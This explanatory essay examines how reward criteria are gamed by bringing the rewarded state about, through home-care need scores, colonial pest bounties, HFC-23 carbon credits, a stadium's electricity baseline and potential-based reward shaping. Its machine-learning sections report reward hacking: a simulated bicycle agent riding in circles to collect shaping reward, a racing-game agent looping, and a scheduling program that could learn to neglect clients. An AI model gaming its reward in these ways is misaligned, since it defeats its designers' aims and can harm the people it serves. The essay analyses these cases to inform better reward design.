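# How objectives that reward observable states are gamed by bringing those states about

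## Criteria, observable states and the ways to satisfy them

Health insurers, welfare offices, sports leagues and designers of learning software all give rewards based on something they can observe. An insurer pays a health plan more for a member with a recorded illness, a transplant registry moves the sickest patients up its list, and a recommendation program earns points when viewers keep watching. These signs stand in for things that are hard to observe directly, such as a patient's need or a viewer's satisfaction. Anyone who gains from the reward then has a reason to influence the sign. Economists call such arrangements perverse incentives, and AI researchers call it reward hacking when a program collects its reward without achieving what its designers wanted. Someone can change the sign in two very different ways, by reporting it falsely or by making it come true.

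A *criterion* is the rule that turns observations into a reward, a payment or a place in a ranking. Its *target* is what the designer wanted the criterion to serve. The *optimiser* is the person, organisation or program that tries to do well on the criterion. An *observable state* is any condition of the world that somebody can see, test or record, such as a blood-pressure reading, a lost match or a click. Many criteria use a *need score* or a *risk score*, which are numbers computed from observed features. A need score measures how badly off someone is, and a risk score measures how likely or costly a bad outcome is.

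### A home-care provider and its need score

Suppose a municipality pays a company to look after frail people at home. Each month a nurse from the company fills in a questionnaire about washing, dressing, walking and memory, and the answers give each client a need score from 0 (manages alone) to 10 (needs help with everything). The municipality's target is for clients to live as well as their health allows and for help to go where people need it most. Its criterion for paying the company could be either the score, at 100 euros a month per point, or a fall in the score, at 100 euros for each point lost since the last assessment.

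Under the first rule, the company has three options for a client whose true score is 4. If it *falsifies the record*, the nurse ticks "cannot wash alone" for a woman who washes alone, and the file shows a 7. If it *induces the state*, the aides cancel her daily walk and dress her themselves because that is quicker. After some months she has lost the strength to take the walk or dress herself, and an honest nurse also writes down a 7. If it *serves the target*, it keeps up the walks and perhaps brings her down to a 3. If care costs the company 60 euros per point of true need, the monthly sums are as follows.

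| Response | True need | Recorded need | Fee | Cost of care | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 4 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| Falsify the record | 4 | 7 | 700 | 240 | 460 |
| Induce the state | 7 | 7 | 700 | 420 | 280 |
| Serve the target | 3 | 3 | 300 | 180 | 120 |

The company earns least by helping its client. It earns most by falsifying her file, which brings in the higher fee without any extra care, but an auditor can detect this by comparing the file with the woman's condition. Suppose the municipality checks one file in four each month and fines the company 1,200 euros for a false one. The expected fine is 300 euros, which cancels the whole gain from falsifying. The 280 euros gained from neglect are unaffected because the file matches her condition, so neglect becomes the most profitable option. These figures are invented, and a company whose extra care costs more than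 the extra fee would have no reason to induce the state that brings that fee. Still, the general concern is that better checks on records can push an optimiser from falsifying a state to bringing it about.

Under the second rule, which pays for drops in a client's score, a company now earns money by helping. A new client who arrives at 6 and improves to 4 brings in 200 euros. But both kinds of cheating are still possible. The nurse can record an 8 at the first visit for someone who is really a 6, or the company can let a client get worse and then collect payment for her recovery. The company can repeat this second cycle, which is the simplest example of a reward loop.

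The two kinds of cheating differ in whether the state exists when it is recorded, but some tricks are close to the border. If an aide puts the client's walking frame in another room just before the nurse arrives, the client really cannot cross the floor, and the nurse's note saying so is true. The state lasts only an hour, but it counts as induced because the company brought it about for the sake of the score.

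The provider may also be software, and research on such software uses a few standard terms. An *agent* is anything that chooses between actions. The *state* is whatever in the agent's current situation affects what happens next, which here means each client's condition and the staff on duty. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as sending an aide on Tuesday or cancelling the visit. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives afterwards, which here is the month's payment. A learning program tries out actions and, over time, shifts its policy towards those that have brought more reward.

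Such a program can neglect clients without wishing to. If higher payments follow cancelled walks often enough, the learning procedure makes cancelled walks more frequent. This is what it means for a program to bring about a state "because the criterion rewards it". How a program can raise a score also depends on the actions available to it. One that plans visits but has no access to the client files cannot falsify a score, but it can still raise one by increasing a client's need for care.

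### Why it matters that the rewarded state is a bad one

If the municipality reversed its rule and paid 100 euros for every client who can walk to the corner shop, the company could still lie. But if it set out to produce the rewarded state, some old people would end up able to walk to the shop, which is roughly what the municipality wanted. The company might do little for their memory or loneliness, and that would be a real loss, but it would come from what the company left undone. When the criterion rewards need, risk or damage, the rewarded state is itself the loss. The better the company gets at producing that state, the more harm it does, even if every record is true. Theorists of scoring rules distinguish gaming a score from improving the features behind it, but when the score measures need, the danger may be a real change in those features.

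A municipality still has good reason to pay by need, because frail clients cost more. With a flat fee per client, the company would lose money on them and look for healthy clients instead. Employment offices have had a similar problem. When they rated staff by the number of people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed the service, a practice known as creaming. Paying by need removes the incentive to avoid difficult cases but creates a different one.

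### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The best-known wording of this idea is Marilyn Strathern's, written in 1997 about audits in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, quotes it: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". By "target" she means the criterion people are told to score well on, not the aim behind it.

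The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea through his work on evaluating government programmes. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Under Campbell's law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to distort the process it should monitor. His examples show both effects. Police departments under pressure to solve a high share of crimes made their records false by leaving out some complaints, or put off recording complaints until they had solved the case. American military units in Vietnam, judged by the number of enemy bodies on the battlefield, acquired a new goal of having real bodies to count, and Campbell connected the massacre at My Lai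 with that goal.

Strathern's sentence fits the false 7 in the nurse's file, since a score that anyone can inflate no longer measures need. It does not fit the neglected client, because her need really is 7 and the score still measures it accurately. Goodhart's own version fits her case somewhat better, because one regularity has broken down: a high score used to indicate age or illness, and now it may indicate a provider that withholds care. The second half of Campbell's law fits her case fully. But a designer cannot work out from either law which route a given optimiser will take, and the choice of remedy depends on that. Someone who knows only that "the metric will be gamed" may well buy a stricter audit, which will not help if the company's files are all correct.

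### Cobras in Delhi, rats in Hanoi

The usual example of an induced state is a story about Delhi under British rule. In the story, the government offers a bounty for dead cobras, so residents start breeding them. When the government finds out and stops paying, the breeders release their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in a 2001 book. Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor, retold it on the radio programme Freakonomics in 2012, identifying the official in charge only as "the British governor, or whoever".

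The story that people bred cobras to collect bounties is an anecdote with little evidence behind it, as Le Breton (2024) observes in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*. The fullest search for its origin is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, an archive study by Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group. The bounties were real. In 1872 the Madras Presidency began to pay two annas for every venomous snake, and the monthly count rose from 74 in March of that year to 425,057 in March 1873. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A London newspaper reporting the cut said "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the money, but doubted this because the scrubland held more than enough wild ones. By 1877 officials in Bombay treated the danger as obvious. They refused to raise their own rewards because this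 would put "a premium on breeding them", but they cited no case of anyone doing so.

Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society called such breeding "highly improbable". Its secretary thought the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical authority at the India Office, argued that breeding could never pay because snakes take so long to grow. His opinion should be treated with some caution, since he wanted more bounties and had a motive to dismiss objections to them. The rescue group, which has a cause of its own, found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. Missing records don't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra, but the rumours trace back through Madras, Bengal and Bombay, and nothing in them supports the story of Delhi and the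 released snakes.

There is much better evidence for the story of the rats of Hanoi. In the 1990s the American historian Michael Vann requested a file titled "Destruction of Animals in the City" from the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. It held about a hundred identical forms recording the number of rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902, he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview about Vann's book of the same name. The French had built modern sewers under their part of the city, brown rats had moved in, and plague was spreading along the steamship routes from southern China. In the first week 7,985 rats were killed, according to IFLScience's *The Great Rat Massacre of 1902 and How It Backfired Spectacularly*. On Freakonomics, Vann read out further entries of 7,442 rats for 19 May and 20,114 for 12 June. The numbers then fell, and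 the last form recorded none.

The city also paid a bounty, one cent per rat according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. It accepted a tail as proof because its civil servants did not want to handle thousands of carcasses. Then people noticed live rats without tails. A health official found a rat farm in a village just outside the city limits, and the authorities uncovered a network smuggling rats into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

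These tricks worked in different ways. A tail stood for a dead rat, so cutting one off and releasing the animal falsified a record. Breeding rats for the bounty produced the very state that the city was paying to be rid of. The farmers Vann describes did both, since they released the tailless rats to breed again. The smugglers brought in real rats from places that the programme was never meant to clear. If the clerks had insisted on whole carcasses, they would have ended the tail-cutting, but farmers could still have bred rats and killed them before delivery. A pair of rats can produce 35 to 70 young a year, according to Saigoneer, so Fayrer's objection about slow-growing snakes does not apply to rats.

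Vann's accounts differ on whether the city offered the bounty before or after the large rat counts of May and June. On Freakonomics, hired exterminators killed those rats, and the city offered the bounty to the public only after the exterminators had failed to make a noticeable difference to the rat population. In the later conversation with Franceschini, the city announced the bounty in April, after the sewer workers had gone on strike, and the large counts seem to fall under it. If the Freakonomics account is right, the farms contributed nothing to the 20,114 rats of 12 June. In either version, the forms count rats reported killed, so they cannot show how many tails came from farmed rats or whether Hanoi ended up with more living rats than before. The evidence for the farming is the official's discovery, and Vann gives no figure for its extent.

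A more recent bounty shows how a bad state can grow without anyone causing it for the money. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, began to pay hunters 40 dollars for each feral pig's tail. Robert Holtfreter, who studied the animals for Auburn University, told Freakonomics that he had put the population at around 1,000 when the bounty began. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed more kills than that, yet the density of pigs had risen. Some of the claims were surely false. One information sheet listed 30 kills on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks, and a local meat processor had received calls from people who wanted tails. But the programme's reporter found no one who had bred pigs on the base. A drought had ended, and the base let hunters take cafeteria leftovers as bait, which fed far more pigs than the hunters shot. The hunters put the food out to bring pigs within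 range, and the extra litters were a side effect. Inspecting tails could not have revealed this, and a ban on pig farming would not have prevented it.

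## Creating a problem and being paid to remove it

The rat farmers of Hanoi needed new rats for every payment. But if a municipality pays a home-care company whenever a client's need for care decreases, the company can earn repeatedly from the same client, as long as the need rises again between payments. A *reward loop* is any sequence of steps that returns to its starting state and yields a net gain each time.

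The company receives a fee c for each point by which a client's need falls, and we assume it loses nothing when need rises. If it lets a client's need rise from 4 to 7 and then brings her back to 4, it receives nothing for the rise and 3c for the fall. At 100 euros a point, it receives 300 euros each time it does this.

The company also has to pay for the trouble it causes. Take a client for whom 4 is the best level her health allows, and assume as before that care costs 60 euros a month per point of true need. If she spends one month at 7, her care costs an extra 180 euros. Physiotherapy costs, say, 20 euros for each point she regains, or 60 euros in all. The round brings in 300 euros and costs 240, so the company keeps 60. If physiotherapy cost 40 euros a point, the company would earn nothing. It would lose money if she spent a second month at 7, which would add another 180 euros of care.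 In general, if she spends m months at the higher level and treatment costs r euros per point, a round earns 3(c − 60m − r) euros, so the loop stops being profitable once 60m + r reaches c.

That condition doesn't depend on the size of the swing. If the municipality refused to pay for more than one point at a time, the company would earn 20 euros a round instead of 60, but it would still have a reason to repeat the cycle. The incentive depends on the gap between the fee and the cost of earning it, and a municipality that wants companies to attempt difficult rehabilitation will set a generous fee. Meanwhile, a company that keeps this client at 4 all year, which is the best anyone can do for her, earns nothing from the rule.

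A company can also record a change in the client's condition that never happened. If the nurse writes 7 in March and 4 in April, the company collects 300 euros without paying for extra care. The audit described earlier would cancel that gain, but not the 60 euros the company makes when the client's condition really worsens and then improves.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

A well-known reward loop in machine learning comes from the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*). At each moment the program received the bicycle's lean, how fast the lean was changing and the position of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn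 the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback about balance was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. The program needed about 500 falls on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

A program learning to ride a bicycle falls soon after making a mistake, but it gets no such quick feedback about a distant goal. If it steers more or less at random, it may never reach the goal and get the reward it could learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called *reward shaping*. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), include their description of this behaviour and their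 remark that the reward rule favoured it.

If the circle has a radius of 30 metres and the goal lies outside it, each lap takes the bicycle 60 metres nearer to the goal and then 60 metres further away. The program received a reward for the first half of each lap and no penalty for the second. Riding straight to the goal would have earned the reward for those 60 metres only once. Every distance measurement was correct, so better instruments would not have prevented the circling.

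Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions followed by the goal. The rider loses 1 point for each step along the row, in either direction, and earns 100 for the last step into the goal. A designer who wants the rider to learn faster then adds 3 points for every step to the right along the row. A step right now earns a net 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so the pair returns the rider to where it started with a gain of 1 point. The rider can repeat the pair without limit, so it always does better by putting off the goal. With a bonus of 1.5 points, the same pair would lose half a point, and the rider would head for the goal. As in the home care example, the loop gains points only when the bonus exceeds the total penalty for the round trip.

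Such loops can also arise without shaping rewards. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a program that went around in circles in a racing game where the obvious goal was to finish the race.

### Paying for differences in a potential

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general remedy. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and rewards the agent for the change in potential from one state to the next. In the row of four positions, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. The agent still gains an extra 3 points for a step right, but now loses an extra 3 for a step left. The two steps together total 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

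The full formula also allows for delay. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much less a reward counts for each step that the agent has to wait for it. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, and the reverse. This holds for any bounded potential and however the environment responds to the agent's actions. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and discount each one by the time at which it arrives:

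[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does the term for every other intermediate state. These terms cancel, leaving only those for the first and last states (a telescoping sum). If the path goes on forever and γ is below 1, the last state's term shrinks to zero and −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent did not choose its starting state, so every policy collects the same total from the extra rewards, and the ranking of policies does not change. Without discounting (γ = 1), the last term does not shrink, so Klassen adds the condition that every policy eventually ends in the same final state, which makes the last term equal for all policies.

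Comparing the actions in a single state s also shows why the result holds. The extra reward lowers the long-run value of each action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. It lowers the value of every policy by that amount too, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

The extra reward cannot change which policy is best, but it can speed up learning. A learner that bases its decisions on estimates of future reward has to start with some estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that adding the potential to those starting estimates leads to the same updates as giving the shaping reward. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are promising, and the learner has to correct a bad guess through experience.

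Ng and colleagues also show that any change to the rewards that doesn't follow the formula, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Some of these changes are still safe in particular tasks. For example, the bonus of 1.5 points for steps to the right does not come from a potential, because steps to the left have no matching deduction, but it is harmless in Klassen's row because each step loses a full point. If steps back lost no points, the same bonus would create a loop. A designer who knows the task can therefore safely make more kinds of change, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies of a given task unchanged.

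Designers usually know a little about the environment. They may know, for instance, that a robot cannot jump across a room, without knowing where the walls are. The original proof of necessity did not cover this situation because it assumed that any state might follow any other. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) covers many such cases. It assumes only that the designer knows which moves are possible and that, where a state has several possible successors, different actions could lead to each of them. Under these assumptions, potentials are still the only additions that are safe in every environment that fits the designer's knowledge.

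Their paper also gives an intuitive account of loops by treating a potential as the height of a landscape and the shaping reward as its slope, or *gradient*. Suppose a walker earns 1 euro for each metre climbed and pays 1 euro for each metre descended. The final balance depends only on the heights of the start and end points, so a round trip earns nothing. If a walker could profit from a round trip, no map of heights could produce those payments under this rule. The bicycle's original reward allowed such a profit because it paid for climbing and charged nothing for coming down.

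The same idea gives a test for a payment rule, which is to compare what it pays for two two-step routes with the same start and end. Jenner and colleagues call the difference the *curl*, and it is zero for every reward that comes from a potential. Under the rule that pays only for falls, the company earns nothing for a client who stays at 4 for two months, but 300 euros for a client who goes from 4 to 7 and back to 4. The curl is not zero, so the rule does not come from a potential. The municipality could discover this from its price list before signing a contract, without predicting how any company would behave.

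### Charging the company when need rises

To remove the profit from creating need and then reducing it, the municipality can charge 100 euros for every point by which need rises. Without discounting, this amounts to a potential of minus 100 euros per point of need.

| Step | Pay for falls only | Pay for falls, charge for rises |
|---|---|---|
| Need rises from 4 to 7 | 0 | −300 |
| Need falls from 7 to 4 | +300 | +300 |
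| Extra care and physiotherapy | −240 | −240 |
| Gain from the round | +60 | −240 |

A new client who improves from 6 to 4 still brings in 200 euros, and the company keeps the money for as long as she stays at 4. The charge works even if the municipality never learns why a client declined. That is an advantage over inspecting the care, since an inspector would struggle to prove that an aide cancelled a walk for the wrong reason.

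But the charge also applies to need that rises by itself. The need of a client with Parkinson's disease may rise from 4 to 7 in a year under excellent care, and the company then owes 300 euros. In the theorem this does not change the agent's choice, because an unavoidable charge is the same under every policy. A real company, however, can refuse the client, an option the theorem does not include, and the municipality would then be back with the creaming it wanted to avoid. The municipality could waive the charge for the decline expected from the disease, but somebody would have to estimate that decline, and the company would gain from a pessimistic estimate.

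The starting level causes a similar problem. It remains in the sum as Φ(s₀), and the theorem takes it as given, but the company's own nurse makes the first assessment and can still inflate it.

Without discounting, the fees and charges add up to 100 euros times the difference between the first and last scores. If the contract ends in December, the company can leave a client at 7 until the autumn and bring her back to 4 for the final assessment without losing any of the fee. The fee gives the company no reason to help her sooner, though the cost of caring for her at 7 might. With discounting and a contract that never ends, the exact formula pays the same total whatever care the company provides. A potential removes loops because it adds no incentive of its own, so something else in the contract has to reward good care.

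For the same reason, adding a potential does not remove existing bad incentives. Suppose the municipality keeps its first rule, which pays 100 euros a month per point of need, and adds the symmetric charge. Letting a client decline from 4 to 7 still raises the company's margin by 120 euros a month. The company recovers the one-off charge of 300 euros in two and a half months and profits from the neglect after that, as it did before.

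### Carbon credits for a waste gas

Chemical companies found a reward loop of this kind in the international carbon market, where the sums were much larger. They made HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for Teflon. Making it also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. A 2005 technical paper by the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC, explained that plants vented most of this gas into the air because it had few buyers and, not being toxic, was unregulated.

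The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, gave plants in developing countries a reason to burn HFC-23 instead of releasing it. A project earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Each credit allowed a buyer in an industrialised country to emit one more tonne. The rules counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

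A plant that makes 100 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces between 1.5 and 4 tonnes of HFC-23, a waste gas. By burning 3 tonnes of HFC-23, the plant could earn 35,100 credits, worth 351,000 euros at 10 euros each, at a cost of roughly 9,000 euros. The credits were worth more than twice as much as the refrigerant, which sold for about 160,000 euros in late 2005. One more tonne of HFC-23 from the same output would add 117,000 euros in credits. Credit prices peaked above 24 euros in 2008, while the cost of destruction stayed below 1 euro per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016).

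Michael Wara, an American legal scholar, drew attention to these margins early on. He told Marketplace, in *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), that the scheme was directing the developed world's money for emission cuts in poorer countries into this one industry. He objected mainly to the cost, since buyers had spent billions on improvements that the factories could have made for a small fraction of that. High margins gave the plants a motive to make more waste, but they do not show that any plant did so.

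The rules gave some protection by admitting only plants that were already producing in the early 2000s and capping the credits each could claim. In April 2010 campaigners asked the CDM's methodology panel to revise the crediting rules, using evidence from the plants' own submissions. According to EIA (2010), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, the amounts of refrigerant and waste gas at many plants matched the amounts eligible for credit. Two plants made less waste per tonne of product while they could not claim credits, and more once they could claim again. A later EIA report adds that one plant stopped making HCFC-22 altogether when its credits ran out and resumed when it became eligible for more.

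EIA wanted the credits stopped, so its account needs independent support. The UN's methodology panel examined the request and confirmed its specific concerns. Using data from registered projects, Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods without credits than in periods with them, and that the CDM's rules seemed to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants made. Weaker evidence comes from an Indian producer, GFL, whose closing stock of refrigerant grew from 349 units in 2005 to 3,599 in 2010, according to DNA India's *Are toxic gases being created just to earn carbon credits*. GFL may have been making refrigerant for the by-product, but it may also have misjudged its market.

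The plants could do all this with accurate meter readings. They made the gas, burned it and reported the amounts, so the credits rewarded an induced state. Making a gas and then destroying it leaves the air above the factory as it was, but total emissions rise when somebody uses the credit. If a plant burns a tonne of HFC-23 that it would otherwise have vented, it prevents the equivalent of 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the buyer emits 11,700 tonnes more, and the total stays the same. If the plant made that tonne in order to burn it, it prevents no emissions, and the buyer still emits the extra 11,700 tonnes. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, makes the same point about total emissions.

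How much this added to global emissions is in dispute. The CDM issued over 540 million credits to 19 HFC-23 projects, about a third of its total supply. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) compare the credits issued to 12 projects in China and Mexico with their actual reductions between 2006 and 2013. They confirm that some plants received credits for reductions that had not happened. But at other plants, strict rules left a good deal of real destruction uncredited, and companies carried on because the credited part was so profitable. The two amounts nearly cancelled out, so the average project may have done little harm to the climate. This is a discussion paper, so it may not have been peer reviewed, and they caution that the result may not apply to gases that cost more to destroy. Even if the totals balance, the incentive remains, because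 uncredited destruction at one plant gives another no reason to stop making extra waste.

The evidence from Russia is clearer. Russian factories took part in Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for countries with emission limits. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied four plants that burned HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another strong greenhouse gas. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reported that these plants had together received 54 million of the 863 million credits issued under the scheme. At one plant, production had historically generated SF6 at a rate of 2 per cent. After the plant began claiming credits, the rate reached 16.9 per cent.

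At two or more of the plants, waste gas rose with no matching rise in the main product, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so higher output does not explain these increases. The timing also points to the credits. In 2011 three projects removed safeguards from their project documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels, Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reported. The fourth plant had never applied such safeguards. Kollmuss told The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to what happened when credits became available. In the same article, Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the accusation. Producing extra waste gas and being paid to destroy it is profitable whether or not it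 involves fraud.

On paper, Joint Implementation had something like the symmetric charge that the CDM lacked. Developing countries had no emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, so nobody there paid when waste gas increased. Russia had a limit and could not count a reduction it sold towards its own target. But after the collapse of Soviet industry, Russia's emissions were far below that limit, so it could easily spare the allowances. Any cost would also have fallen on the government, while the factories earned the credits. A charge for making a problem worse works only if it falls on whoever decides to make it worse and is large enough to matter to them.

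### How the rules changed

In 2010 the UN began to review a dozen HFC-23 projects that held two-thirds of all the credits issued up to then. Members of the CDM's board defended the payments as necessary to get the gas destroyed, according to Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters*. The largest market was Europe, where installations used more than 46 million HFC-23 credits in 2009, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010). The European Union then banned these credits from its trading scheme, as did New Zealand. Without those buyers, plants could no longer profit from making extra gas to destroy, but they also lost the reward for destroying gas they would have made anyway.

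Regulators also wrote a stricter sixth version of the crediting method. Carbon Pulse expected it to change little, because credits had become so cheap that taking part was no longer worthwhile for many projects. Schneider had proposed an ambitious benchmark for the waste that the rules assume a plant would otherwise emit. With this benchmark, a plant earns nothing for burning waste above the allowed amount, so it has no reason to run its process badly. It could still make more refrigerant to get more creditable waste, so a limit on the waste rate must be paired with a limit on output.

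Another proposal is to remove the profit margin. I4CE (2014), a paper from a French climate-economics institute, describes a fund that would pay for the destruction of HFC-23 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The fund could prevent emissions equivalent to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2020 for less than $0.20 a tonne. In the home-care example, this would mean lowering the fee c until it only just covered the cost of the treatment. A plant that made extra waste would get back only what it spent on burning it. Plants would not profit from joining either, so such a fund may need a legal duty to destroy the gas to reach those that would not join voluntarily.

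## Moving the baseline against which change is measured

A company that has to pay for every rise in a client's need can no longer profit from raising that need and lowering it again. It can still profit from a high starting score, because any payment for change also depends on the *baseline*, the level or course of events against which the change is measured. If the municipality sets a baseline B, finds a need of N in June and pays c euros per point, the company receives c(B − N). Raising B by a point earns the company as much as lowering N by a point, and may cost much less.

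The simplest baseline is a past level, such as last December's score. The company can raise it by letting the client decline before December, or by recording a decline that did not happen.

An announced plan can also serve as the baseline. The company might file a care plan forecasting that the client's need will reach 7 by June, then collect a fee for every point below that. Because the company chooses the forecast, it will predict a 9 unless a pessimistic plan puts it at some disadvantage.

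The municipality could instead measure change against an estimate of what would have happened without the company's help. This is the fairest baseline in principle, since the company earns nothing for a client who would have recovered anyway. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so the estimate has to come from similar clients or the client's own history, and the company may supply some of the data. The company can also pick clients for whom the estimate is too pessimistic and collect the fee without helping anybody. The carbon credits for HFC-23 used this kind of baseline, which a plant could raise by making more waste gas.

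### Neglect before the contract starts

Suppose a new contract, starting on 1 January, pays a care company 100 euros for each point by which a client's need falls and charges it 100 euros for each point by which her need rises. The company already looks after her under an older contract that pays a flat fee. Her need is 4, the best her health allows. In the autumn the aides cancel her walks, and she spends December at 7. An honest nurse records 7 as the starting score. In January physiotherapy brings her back to 4.

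As in the reward loop described earlier, the company earns 300 euros, spends 240 on extra care and physiotherapy, and keeps 60. But here the charge for rises in need doesn't prevent this, because her need rose before the charge applied. The company can do this only once per contract, but it can do it again at every renewal if each new contract starts with a fresh assessment and nobody charges for rises in the weeks before it.

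If the nurse had simply recorded a score of 7 for a client who was at 4, the company would have kept the whole 300 euros. An independent assessor at the start of the contract would catch the false score, but would confirm a 7 for a client who had really declined.

The municipality could instead use the average score over the previous twelve months. Eleven months at 4 and one at 7 average 4.25, so neglecting and then treating her would cost the company 240 euros and earn it 25. Raising the baseline by the full three points would mean keeping her at 7 for a year, which would cost 2,160 euros in extra care. But a long average is wrong for anyone whose health has just changed. A man who scored 4 for eleven months and 8 in the twelfth, after a stroke, has a baseline of 4.33. If the company gets him down to 5, it owes the municipality 67 euros even though it has improved his score by three points.

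A score that a hospital recorded before anyone knew about the contract would be harder to influence, but it would go out of date. Once the first contract has begun, everyone knows that scores affect payments.

### Stadium lights in Baltimore

When demand for electricity gets close to what the grid can supply, the grid operator can pay customers to use less, an arrangement known as *demand response*. A meter can't measure the reduction, because it records only what a customer uses, not what the customer would have used without the payment.

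PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, paid customers for promising to cut their electricity use in emergencies. A company called Enerwise enrolled customers and shared the payments with them. One customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore and the football stadium beside it. FERC, the US energy regulator, settled its case against Enerwise in *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which describes what happened.

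PJM measured a cut by comparing a customer's electricity use during an emergency with a "comparison load", an estimate of its use had there been no emergency. It offered several estimation methods and told companies to choose the most accurate. Enerwise mostly chose the "same day" method, which relied on meter readings from the hours around the emergency. But customers had one or two hours' notice, so they could raise their baseline before the cut began.

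Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in May 2009 to "turn on everything" they could before such events. Enerwise scheduled a test for 2 p.m. on 18 August. In the hours before it, the staff switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then switched them off 15 minutes before the test. They also raised the stadium's electricity use before three real emergencies in 2010. On 24 September, when the Orioles had no game at Camden Yards, witnesses saw the lights come on just after PJM announced an emergency that would start in two hours. The witnesses told PJM, which reported this to FERC.

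Suppose a stadium normally uses 6 megawatts and can cut its use to 3. If it first turns on lights that use another 2 megawatts, the same-day method shows a cut of 5, although the grid has gained only 3. Every meter reading is correct, because the stadium did use the extra power. But it used that power shortly before an emergency, when the grid could least spare it.

The lights did not earn anyone extra money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the Baltimore area beat their joint commitment by more than the lights had contributed. In 2010 PJM noticed the unusual readings before it settled the accounts and refused to accept the same-day method. Under another method, the stadium still met its promise of 4.3 megawatts. The $20,726 in profits that Enerwise had to give up came from a different trick. Enerwise had promised power cuts that required two generators to run together, knowing that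 this might make them trip. Its engineer bypassed a sensor to keep both running during the test, then restored the original setting. Enerwise also paid a penalty of $780,000 and agreed to invest $500,000 in meters and controls. It accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

The case is therefore good evidence that customers can move a same-day baseline, but it doesn't reliably show how much they can earn by doing so. PJM could have removed most of the temptation by using only readings from before the announcement, though a customer who guessed from the weather that an emergency was coming might still have started raising its consumption early.

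### Selling power in order to buy it back

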